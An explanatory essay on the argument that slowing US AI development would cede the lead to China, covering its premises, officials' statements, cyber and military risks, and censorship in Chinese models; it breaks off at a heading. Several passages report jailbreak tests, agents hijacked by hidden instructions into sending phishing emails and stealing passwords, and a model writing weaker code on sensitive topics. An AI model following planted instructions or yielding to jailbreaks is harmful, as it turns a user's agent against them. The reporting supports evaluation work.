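# Would slowing down AI hand it to China and threaten the American way of life?

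## What is the argument, and who makes it?

The urgency argument is the claim that the United States must develop artificial intelligence (AI) fast, because slowing down would give the lead to an adversary, in practice China. President Donald Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and House Speaker Mike Johnson all made the argument in September 2026, the same month that the heads of several leading AI companies asked for a slower pace. An advertising campaign has also presented it to the public. Its supporters speak first of national security, but many also say that the prosperity of American families, or the American way of life, depends on who leads in AI.

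### The technical terms

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers adjust these numbers by running the model over huge amounts of text and other data, a process called training. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Compute is the computing power, mostly advanced chips, that developers need to train and run models. It matters a lot in the dispute with China because chips, unlike ideas, are physical objects that a government can count and stop at a border.

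Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train a model to behave the way they want, rather than programming its behaviour line by line, and then test whether the training worked. Testing takes time, which is one reason people who worry about alignment tend to favour a slower pace.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and it comes in degrees. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an essay on 30 November 2026 that today's models cannot yet build a successor without human involvement but may be able to soon. Anthropic's model Claude already writes more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay.

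Both sides of the dispute appeal to recursive self-improvement. Opponents of a slowdown argue that if AI research begins to speed itself up, a country that is a few months ahead at that point might gain a much larger lead over its rival, so every month before then matters. Supporters argue that the same process would leave people very little time to notice that a system was misaligned before it helped build the next one.

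### Why the adversary is China

"Foreign adversary" is a legal term in the United States. The Secretary of Commerce applies it to governments or persons with a "long-term pattern or serious instances of conduct" that seriously harms American security. The list in eCFR's *Determination of foreign adversaries*, the government's online text of the regulation, had these entries on 7 August 2026:

- China, including Hong Kong and Macau
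- Cuba
- Iran
- North Korea
- Russia
- the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro

The designation applies only to a set of rules on information and communications technology, so it isn't a general ranking of enemies. A parallel list for rules on sensitive data, in eCFR's *Determination of countries of concern*, includes Venezuela itself instead of Maduro.

Of these, only China has companies that build models close to the frontier. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana called China America's "biggest adversary" in a race he described as moral as well as economic (remarks reproduced in Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). When American officials warn about "adversaries" and AI, they nearly always mean the Chinese government.

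### The five premises

Speeches and interviews tend to compress the argument into a sentence. Written out in full it has five premises:

1. Advanced AI will confer great economic and military power.
2. The Chinese government would use that power against American interests.
3. The American lead is small enough to lose.
4. Slowing down would lose it.
5. Losing it would be worse than the dangers of going fast.

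*AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from American Global Strategies, makes a long case for premises one and two. The consulting firm, which Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien co-founded, argues that AI could soon eclipse nuclear weapons and electricity as a source of national power because it is useful in every sector, from factories to intelligence analysis. It says the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI for surveillance at home and for cyberattacks and influence campaigns abroad, and wants to decide how the rest of the world develops and uses the technology.

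People usually state premise three as a number of months. David Sacks, who was Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that the United States was six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours, a group that researches AI risk and careers, quotes the remark in its episode *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Amodei disagrees with Sacks about pace and wants to slow down, but he gives a similar range of six to 12 months at most.

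Premise four is about cause and effect, and it does not follow from premise three. ChinaTalk, a newsletter that covers Chinese technology, describes the common intuition in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* It is that if American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would continue at about the same rate until they overtook them. On that assumption, a six-month American lead would shrink to four and a half months after a six-week delay, or to three months after six months at half speed. China would catch up only once the time lost equaled the whole lead, so premise four may be true of a two-year moratorium but false of a short delay. These assumptions could be wrong in either direction. Recursive self-improvement could make a few lost weeks matter much more, while an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers if they depend on American work to keep up. ChinaTalk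 concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think.

People who make the argument give premise five the least attention, although the argument depends on it as much as on the others. The premise compares the harm of a Chinese lead with the harm from accidents, misuse or loss of control that haste might bring, so it needs an estimate of both.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If AI gives only modest power, or if Beijing would not use it against Americans, then losing the lead is mainly a commercial setback. If the lead is too large to lose, or if slowing down would not lose it, then hurrying is not necessary to keep it. And someone who accepts the first four premises can still choose to slow down because they think an unsafe system built in a hurry is the bigger danger.

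This means a person can find every premise plausible and still have reason to doubt the conclusion. If someone gives each of the five premises an 80% chance of being true and treats them as independent, the chance that all five are true is about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This calculation doesn't refute the argument, because the premises are surely not independent, and even a one-in-three chance of a disaster would justify a great deal of effort to prevent it.

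Premises one and five are also in tension, as Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, argues in *The Race to What?* (2026), his reply to Amodei. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues. But he asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. Stronger claims about what AI can do make the danger of building it badly harder to dismiss. He also asks what "leading" means: on which capabilities, by how much, for how long, and how a marginal advantage in the best model becomes military domination. Premise one doesn't answer these questions, and neither do most of its supporters.

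### Delay and transfer

A country can "hand over" the lead in two ways. The first is delay, in which it develops its own technology too slowly and falls behind. The second is transfer, in which it lets a rival get the technology by buying chips, copying models or stealing secrets.

Johnson has warned about both delay and technology transfer. At a meeting of lawmakers and technology executives in March 2026, he said that Congress had to keep AI in the hands of the United States and its allies and "move at the speed that victory demands", according to Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race*. The Trump administration also opposes delay and is trying to limit transfer. In November 2026, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" of what he calls super intelligence. Days earlier, his Commerce Department had issued a rule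 meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely through data centres in Southeast Asia and Brazil, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*.

Others worry about only one of the two. American Global Strategies is alarmed by anything that might slow American companies, including AI-specific regulation, copyright limits on training data, slow permits for power plants, and antitrust cases. But it thinks export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, may no longer be useful because they push China to develop substitutes. Amodei wants nearly the opposite, with tighter export controls and slower development of the most advanced AI.

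The distinction between delay and transfer matters because the remedies can conflict. Avoiding delay means moving faster, while preventing transfer requires security, which takes time. Anthropic pushed back the training of its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026, partly to protect the model's weights better. Moving faster can even increase transfer, because each new American model gives Chinese developers something new to learn from. They can do this most directly through distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A government that assumed every delay helps China could end up giving Chinese developers more to copy.

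### How the argument developed

In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world leader in AI by 2030, and Americans have cited it as proof of intent ever since. Hopes for engagement with China were already fading in Washington. In the Wilson Center's *Ten Steps to Win the AI Race*, a former member of Congress recalls voting in 2001 to keep normal trade relations with China because he believed digital technology would help spread democracy, and he now says "Oops" about that vote. He calls for action in proportion to the harm that losing the technological edge would do to "our way of life".

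Congress had by then set up a bipartisan commission, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work. It reported in 2021 that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". In the passage quoted in the Wilson Center article, the commission described China as already a peer in many areas of AI and took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. It called for "comprehensive, whole-of-nation action" for the sake of prosperity and welfare as well as security. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, in response to concern about the transfer of technology rather than about delays in American AI development.

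Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, gave the argument its most dramatic form in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought it plausible that by about 2027 AI systems could do the work of AI researchers. Recursive self-improvement would then lead quickly to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and he argued that whoever had it first would gain a decisive military advantage. He also accused American AI companies of guarding their secrets so poorly that they were in effect giving them to the Chinese government. He valued a comfortable lead partly because the leader could use some of that time to work on safety at the critical moment, a point others often omit when they repeat his argument.

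In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, released a model that rivalled the best American ones, for a claimed training cost of $6 million. Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers depend on, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and the investor Marc Andreessen called the release AI's Sputnik moment, as 80,000 Hours recounts. That July the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*.

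A sentence from that plan has been repeated ever since: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", and will reap broad economic and military benefits. An ecosystem includes chips, data centres, software and customers around the world, so a country could have the largest one without having the most capable model. American Global Strategies builds its strategy on this idea, with worldwide adoption of American AI as a main goal alongside innovation. Recursive self-improvement matters much less in a race for the largest ecosystem than in a race for the most capable model, and price matters much more. Speakers switch between the two races without saying so, although a slower pace at the frontier might affect them very differently.

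The timescale has also shrunk. The 2021 commission thought in terms of a decade, and Sacks in months. By June 2026 Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was talking about days. He said that if the United States has a model that finds security holes six days before China does, it can plug them in time, while China can exploit them if it is six days ahead. His example is more concrete than most and concerns a real use of AI, but six days of warning help only if defenders can repair their systems in that time.

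### What officials said in September 2026

Bessent made the starkest statement. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he told an audience in Washington on 8 September, according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He said that if China pulled away on AI, nothing else would matter, and the American defence budget would not protect the country. NDTV Profit's *Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI* quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Bloomberg took the remarks to be aimed partly at Americans who object to large data centres near their homes, so the argument is used in local planning disputes as well as in debates about safety.

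Four days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed its sentiment. Johnson responded on CNN the next morning that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us", according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. On 15 September he told reporters that losing the edge to China "has serious national security implications for every American family", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

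On both occasions, though, Johnson said that companies were free to slow down if they wanted to. This is hard to reconcile with premise four, because the country loses a month whether a company chooses a month's delay or Congress orders it. Johnson could fairly reply that a legal moratorium binds every developer and is hard to lift once China starts to gain. But that is an objection to a particular kind of law, and it doesn't apply to a voluntary slowdown by all the leading companies.

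Trump went further than either. On the day of Johnson's CNN interview, he said he wanted to keep the American lead "because who wins AI wins". On 14 September he wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it, according to Hindustan Times' *Only control AI needs is high IQ President*. On 26 September, just after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared warnings about AI to what he called "hoaxes", including climate change. He said people were calling for a slowdown because "we're leading China by a lot", according to an Al Jazeera report republished by ChinaTechNews as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

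These statements don't fit together well. Premise three requires a lead small enough to lose, but Trump says it is large. Bessent took both positions on 8 September. In another appearance that day, at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, he said that Chinese companies could never overtake American ones because they only copied them, and he compared distillation to looking over a classmate's shoulder, which never earns the higher mark. El Financiero's *EU advierte que ‘no habrá pasado mañana’ si China toma delantera* (2026) reported the two speeches side by side. The two positions are partly compatible. A lead may be large in chips and revenue but small in months, and companies that can't overtake a leader by copying while it advances might still do so if it stops. But if Chinese developers can only copy, they would have less to copy whenever American developers slowed down, and it is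 hard to see how they would then pull away.

Trump deals with premise five by denying that there is much danger to weigh against losing the lead. If the dangers of speed are a hoax, losing the lead is worse by default. This makes the argument easy to state, but it also makes it depend on a claim about AI safety that many of the people who build the models reject.

### The moderate version

Bessent and Trump make the strong version of the argument, that the United States must keep its lead and therefore cannot slow down. Amodei is the best-known advocate of a moderate version, that the United States must keep its lead but can do so while slowing down. He agrees that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and Anthropic has published scenarios of how the contest might stand in 2028. But he thinks companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, so that safety work can keep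 up. He would make up for the slower pace by cutting off transfer to China, through stricter chip controls and action against distillation. Of the five premises, he accepts the first three, denies that a measured delay would lose the lead, and judges that full speed carries dangers of its own too large to accept.

Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down as well. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies call the fears about AI overblown or self-serving. The suspicion of self-interest is reasonable, since rules can protect established companies from newcomers, but it applies equally to companies that oppose rules to save money.

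The administration is open to some cooperation with China on AI. Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries should exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, though neither should have illusions about their differences, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had said in June that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead. The strong version of the argument therefore allows talks with Beijing, but not about slowing down.

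*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who regard both versions as ways to contain China and preserve American dominance. State media have an obvious interest in saying so, but they are right on the narrow point, since Amodei and Bessent both want the United States to stay ahead. One of the experts, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, also predicted that no company would slow down, because each wanted the others to slow while it kept going. Ten weeks later, Anthropic announced its delay. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October.

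## What could a government that leads in AI do to people in the United States?

The Chinese government has no authority over people in the United States, so a Chinese lead in AI could harm them only indirectly. People who make the urgency argument usually have one of four routes in mind:

- Chinese hackers use better AI to break into the computers that run American power, water and communications.
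- China's armed forces gain the upper hand, in Asia or over the United States itself.
- AI makes repression cheaper, China exports the tools, and authoritarian standards spread with them.
- Americans use Chinese AI products that censor their answers or send data to China.

These routes would need leads of different sizes. A lead of a few weeks could matter in hacking, while a Chinese chatbot can give Americans censored answers even if China is behind in AI.

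### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

Most of these dangers appear in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May. It describes two scenarios for the contest in 2028, when Anthropic expects AI to be powerful enough to transform economies and armies.

In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, the US government has tightened export controls and acted against distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. When an American company makes a breakthrough in 2028, China doesn't match it until 2029 or 2030. Americans use the time to repair weak computer systems, and much of the world economy runs on American AI.

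In the scenario it warns about, Washington has left the loopholes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. Beijing has put AI to use in industry and the army faster than the United States has. Chinese hackers have broken into more American infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, good-enough AI in poorer countries, which gives Beijing influence there.

Anthropic's introduction raises the possibility that Chinese companies overtake American ones in the neck-and-neck scenario, but its full description of the scenario leaves them slightly behind. That is close to where they stand in 2026. In April, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Much of the harm that Anthropic fears would therefore come from China adopting AI faster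 and selling it more cheaply, and faster development at the American frontier wouldn't by itself prevent either.

Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts:

- **Intelligence:** which countries build the most capable models.
- **Domestic adoption:** which countries make the best use of AI in their own companies and government.
- **Global distribution:** whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on.
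- **Resilience:** which countries stay politically stable while AI changes their economies.

Anthropic ranks model intelligence first because it expects the best models to attract customers and to matter most for national power. But it says China could make up for weaker models through faster adoption and low prices. Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it expects a continuing contest with no finish line, while Trump's claim that "who wins AI wins" assumes there is a finish line.

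Anthropic says an American lead of 12 to 24 months over China "may be possible", though the range is a judgement rather than the result of a calculation. It says Chinese developers keep up by smuggling American chips or renting them in foreign data centres, and by distilling American models. Anthropic argues that if the United States stopped both, its larger supply of chips would start to give it an advantage. More chips allow more experiments, which produce better methods, and better models then help with the next round of research. It says a lead of this size would give democracies time to set rules for AI, strengthen their position in safety talks with Beijing, and reduce the pressure on companies to release models before testing them properly.

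Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it asks for: tighter chip controls, a law making clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and government help in exporting American AI. Each would hold back its Chinese competitors or help American companies sell their products. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, made a similar case to a Senate subcommittee as Anthropic's head of national security. He said that Anthropic had become the fourth most valuable private company in the world and that American government agencies used its products. Anthropic has also turned away some business on the same grounds, by refusing to serve firms anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. Its commercial interest is a good reason to look for evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the claims wrong.

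Nor does Anthropic ask for faster development of frontier AI.

### Cyberattacks on infrastructure

Nearly all large programs contain flaws that nobody has noticed. An attacker who finds one can write an exploit, a piece of code that uses the flaw to take control of a machine. The attacker can chain several exploits to move from an office computer to the systems that control a power station, and leave malicious software there to use later. A capable AI model can speed up each of these steps, so a small team could attack many targets at once.

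China has reportedly planted malware across much of America's critical infrastructure already, without leading in AI. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, describes this in Chivvis and Kahl's *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), and thinks the malware is probably meant to "turn off the lights" if the two countries go to war. American families could lose electricity or water because of a conflict on the other side of the Pacific.

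Anthropic's main example of the added danger from a Chinese lead in AI is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built a model this capable first, the Chinese government would have had first access and could have used it to "further penetrate critical American infrastructure". Anthropic reports that developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month with access to Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. If China had had such a model first, Chinese hackers could have found those bugs before the developers did.

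A short lead in AI would matter most for cyberattacks. The attacker only has to exploit a flaw before the defender fixes it, and malware planted in that time can remain after the lead has gone. A browser company can send its users a fix within days, but a small water utility may run old equipment that it can't easily replace or switch off. A lead of a few weeks could therefore leave some American systems exposed for years.

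Chinese models were still well short of the best American ones in the summer of 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint British and American study from July, tested a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One part used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

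The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, a 32-step job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, so it can break into a small, badly defended network on its own once someone gives it a way in. The network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately built in a path through it, so a real power company should be harder to attack. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights within days, which would let anyone run it.

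The best objection to this route is that China may not be limited by skill. It already seems able to get into American infrastructure. If it has not switched anything off, that is probably because an attack on that scale would be an act of war, and a better model doesn't remove the risk of American retaliation. The objection is weaker for spying, theft and planting malware, which China can do without starting a war and which better AI would make easier.

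### A changed military balance

Military AI could affect Americans through a war or the threat of one. An army can use AI to pick targets, direct large numbers of drones and plan operations faster than its opponent can respond. AI can also speed up research on the chips and materials used in weapons. If these gains together gave China a large enough advantage, it could press its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea with more confidence. The United States, which has treaty commitments in the region, would then have to fight from a weaker position or concede.

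Anthropic says that the Chinese armed forces are already buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support cyberattacks. This is evidence of purchases and intentions, but not much evidence of how well the systems would work in battle. Anthropic also claims that a government could field a new ability, such as better autonomous targeting, in "weeks, not years".

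That may be true of software for drones that an army already has. It is much less likely to be true of anything that needs new equipment, because factories have to produce it, engineers have to test it and soldiers have to learn to use it. Chhabra made a similar point in Anthropic's own testimony to the Senate, warning that America could "sprint ahead" in developing models and still lose its long-term advantage if its government and companies were slow to adopt them.

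Chhabra also said that China's manufacturing and defence industry is more than twice the size of America's, and that its shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times greater. If so, China might gain more from a slightly worse model than the United States gains from the best one. A Chinese lead of a few months in models would probably change the military balance little on its own, but a lead of several years could change it a lot.

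### Could a lead of months be decisive?

Some versions of the urgency argument depend on far more than a shift in the military balance. Bessent's claim that there would be "no day after tomorrow" makes sense only if the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage. This is a lead so far beyond ordinary military superiority that the winner could impose its will on every rival, and none could resist or effectively retaliate.

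The main obstacle to coercing the United States by force is its nuclear weapons, which it keeps on submarines, in underground silos and on bombers. China would have to disable almost all of them at about the same time, or be able to shoot down the missiles that survived. Advanced AI might help it find submarines or break into command systems. But China could not rehearse the attack under real conditions, so its leaders would have to trust an untested system with their country's survival. Even a plan that was 95% successful could leave several Chinese cities destroyed.

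The American monopoly on the nuclear bomb after 1945 lasted only four years and never became lasting dominance, as Drexel (2026) points out in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*. Drexel, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute who favours strong competition with China, still thinks it would have been catastrophic for an adversary to get the bomb first. People usually put the American lead in AI at six to 12 months, far less than the four years the nuclear monopoly lasted.

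Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to think AI might be different, because it could make a lead of a few months worth years of progress at today's pace. If the leader were improving its models ten times as fast as developers do now, a rival six months behind would lack what would take five years to develop at today's pace. A weapon or method of attack that far ahead might get around defences that seem secure today.

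Nobody knows whether progress will speed up that much. Drexel wrote in June that even many optimistic researchers had become sceptical of a sudden takeoff. Amodei is less sceptical because he thinks models may soon be able to build their successors without human involvement. But a model that can build a slightly better one doesn't necessarily make progress ten times faster, because it may still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips.

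The chip supply also makes it harder for China than for the United States to gain a decisive advantage. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. A Chinese company that got a few months ahead would then have to speed up its research with a fraction of the computing power its American rivals had. China's stronger manufacturing would help it later, in turning designs into weapons.

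A Chinese lead of a few months would become decisive only if recursive self-improvement were very fast, China had enough chips to sustain it, and the resulting AI could defeat America's nuclear forces before the United States could respond. That combination looks unlikely on present evidence, but it would be so bad for Americans that even a chance of a few percent is worth a lot of effort to avoid. This doesn't settle whether developing AI faster is the best way to avoid it.

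### Cheaper repression and its export

Dictatorships have always needed large numbers of people to watch, inform on and arrest others. These people cost money and sometimes refuse orders. Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove this limit, because software can monitor cameras, read messages and decide whom to investigate. A government that has such a system can sell it to other governments, which get technical standards along with the equipment and perhaps start to rule the same way.

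China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang, is the clearest evidence. Security agencies there have combined facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring. An opinion article on Fox News cites Human Rights Watch's finding that the system flagged Uyghurs for detention because it predicted that they might commit crimes, not because they had. The article also says that China has more than 200 million surveillance cameras and holds about 70% of the world's surveillance patents. The patent figure is a better measure of how much Chinese companies invent or file than of how many countries use their products. Drexel reports that Chinese "smart cities", with surveillance built in, are spreading across poorer countries.

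China did all this while its AI models trailed America's, so a government can do it without leading in AI. More advanced models would make surveillance cheaper and more thorough, but an American lead wouldn't end the surveillance in Xinjiang. Foreign buyers might also still choose the Chinese system if it costs less and meets their needs.

One objection is that the victims are mostly in China and in the countries that buy its systems. The harm to them is serious, but it threatens the American way of life only if it reaches the United States. Chinese dissidents who live there are the most likely to feel it directly. For everyone else, the argument relies on the idea that the country with the best technology sets the rules for the rest. Sankar makes this claim in *Our Freedom or Their Tyranny* by substituting China for the Soviet Union in a 1957 warning by the physicist Edward Teller. In the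 altered version, the Chinese will advance so far in science that "their way of doing things will be the way".

Drexel points out that American engineers designed the internet to be open and hard to control, yet China turned its own part of it into a powerful tool for censorship and surveillance, with help from American companies. The inventors' values didn't spread with the technology, so it is not clear why Chinese leadership in AI would take away Americans' freedom, as long as they still write their own laws. But other countries have less power to resist China, and more surveillance states would make the world a worse place for Americans to travel, trade and find allies.

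### Chinese AI products in American hands

Chinese AI can affect Americans much more directly when they use it themselves. Chinese regulations require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", and developers train their models to comply. Many then publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An American company can build a homework helper or a customer service chatbot on such a model, and its customers may never learn where the model came from. Kahl worries that models which carry the Communist Party's values will not be "conducive to our way of life".

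People who use a Chinese company's own app send everything they type to that company, which the Chinese government can pressure. They don't have to send the developer anything if they run an open-weight model on their own computer, but the model's answers can still be censored because censorship can be built into the weights.

In September 2025, CAISI compared how often three DeepSeek models and four American ones repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. It ran the DeepSeek weights on its own machines, so any censorship had to come from the models themselves. The test used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American ones, according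 to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. An American who asks in English would therefore see these narratives only a little more often than with an American model, even on the topics where they are most likely to appear.

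In December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% in English. These figures aren't comparable with the DeepSeek ones because CAISI had since expanded its set of questions. The Kimi results suggest that Americans who use AI in Chinese have more reason to worry than those who use it in English.

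The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows* describes a separate government memo, reviewed by Reuters, that reached similar conclusions about models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to the memo, each new version showed more signs of censorship. DeepSeek's model often answered questions about sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, with stock praise for Beijing's commitment to "stability and social harmony".

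Some effects are harder for a user to notice. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) describes research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when a request mentions subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, something a programmer would have no obvious reason to suspect.

However, the censorship can sometimes be removed. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model that developers distilled from it answered that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

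CAISI also tested whether the models would help with harmful requests when given jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI then tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as reading email and running programs. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those based on frontier American models. In simulation, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

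These numbers were out of date for the best Chinese models by the summer of 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, covers what was probably the world's most capable open-weight model when it was released. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 clearly malicious requests for help with hacking, both when CAISI asked directly and when it used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on it. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved writing exploits without an openly malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

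The American models in those tests had the extra filters that their developers add to public versions, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The tests therefore compared the products as people might use them, and don't isolate how well each developer trained its model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards, whichever country the model comes from. Ordinary criminals are the people most likely to misuse these models against Americans, and they could do so whether or not China leads in AI.

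The same is true of censorship. Downloads of DeepSeek models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, even though CAISI found them weaker than American models on almost every test. Low prices and free downloads can put a Chinese model into American products even if it is months behind, so the United States could have this problem even if it stayed a year ahead at the frontier.

Using American models doesn't completely solve the problem either. Fortune (2026) reports research in the journal *Nature* on how Chinese state propaganda gets into the text that American companies use to train their models. There was no evidence that Beijing had deliberately manipulated those models. But its control over what people publish in Chinese may be enough to influence them, and staying ahead of Chinese developers doesn't prevent that.

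The Trump administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to study censorship in Chinese models and publish the results as appropriate, but the published results have become scarcer. Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing its reports. In June 2026 a Republican senator asked the White House to let it resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). CAISI published studies of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 the next month, but neither covers censorship. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained about the omission in a letter to the Commerce Secretary in August. The omission is strange for an administration that calls Chinese AI a threat to every American family, because censorship is one of the few parts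 of that threat that officials can measure in a laboratory.

### Liberty at home

The race could also damage the freedoms it is meant to protect. AI lets any government, not just China's, watch and control people with fewer human enforcers. An American agency could use the same tools to track protesters or decide who gets benefits, and an official under pressure to move fast might skip the safeguards.

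Supporters of the AI race make this objection too. In the Fox News opinion article, a security analyst calls the pace of American investment in AI "right" but thinks the greatest danger is that Americans will "build the same architecture of control" themselves in the name of defeating their adversaries. He expects this to happen through thousands of small decisions that each make some office more efficient, rather than through a single White House order. When he wrote, no binding federal standard specified how much human oversight an automated decision about a citizen requires.

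Drexel argues that American AI may already erode American values more than it supports them. He points to deepfakes, political messages that target individuals, and algorithms that promote extreme content. Chivvis and Kahl discuss the same worry, and Kahl says China and other authoritarian powers are "not the only or primary challenge" to American democracy.

The usual reply is that the United States can beat China in AI without becoming like it, because it has elections, independent courts and a free press. People who object to a surveillance programme can challenge it in court, expose it in the press or vote out the government responsible. They could not do this under the Chinese Communist Party. This difference is real, and it is a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one.

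But these protections work slowly, and work best when there is a law for a court to enforce. The Fox News article proposes that Congress write such a law without slowing the race. Drexel wants a presidential council or congressional commission to work out what democratic AI should look like. Neither proposal requires slower frontier development, because rules on how the police or a benefits office may use AI don't stop a company from training a better model. The reply is less convincing when an administration opposes "any form of robust regulation."

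Rules for government agencies also wouldn't deal with the power of AI companies. In Anthropic's commanding-lead scenario, a small number of American developers, presumably including Anthropic, have the most capable AI in the world, and much of the global economy depends on it. Voters did not choose the people who run those companies and cannot remove them.

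## Do American jobs, incomes and children's prospects depend on which country leads?

If China took the lead in AI, some Americans would lose money directly, especially people who work for American AI companies or own shares in them. For most other families, the effect would depend more on how well their employers use AI and who gets the gains than on which country built the best model. The advertisements that tell families their jobs are at stake don't make this distinction.

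### The advertising campaign

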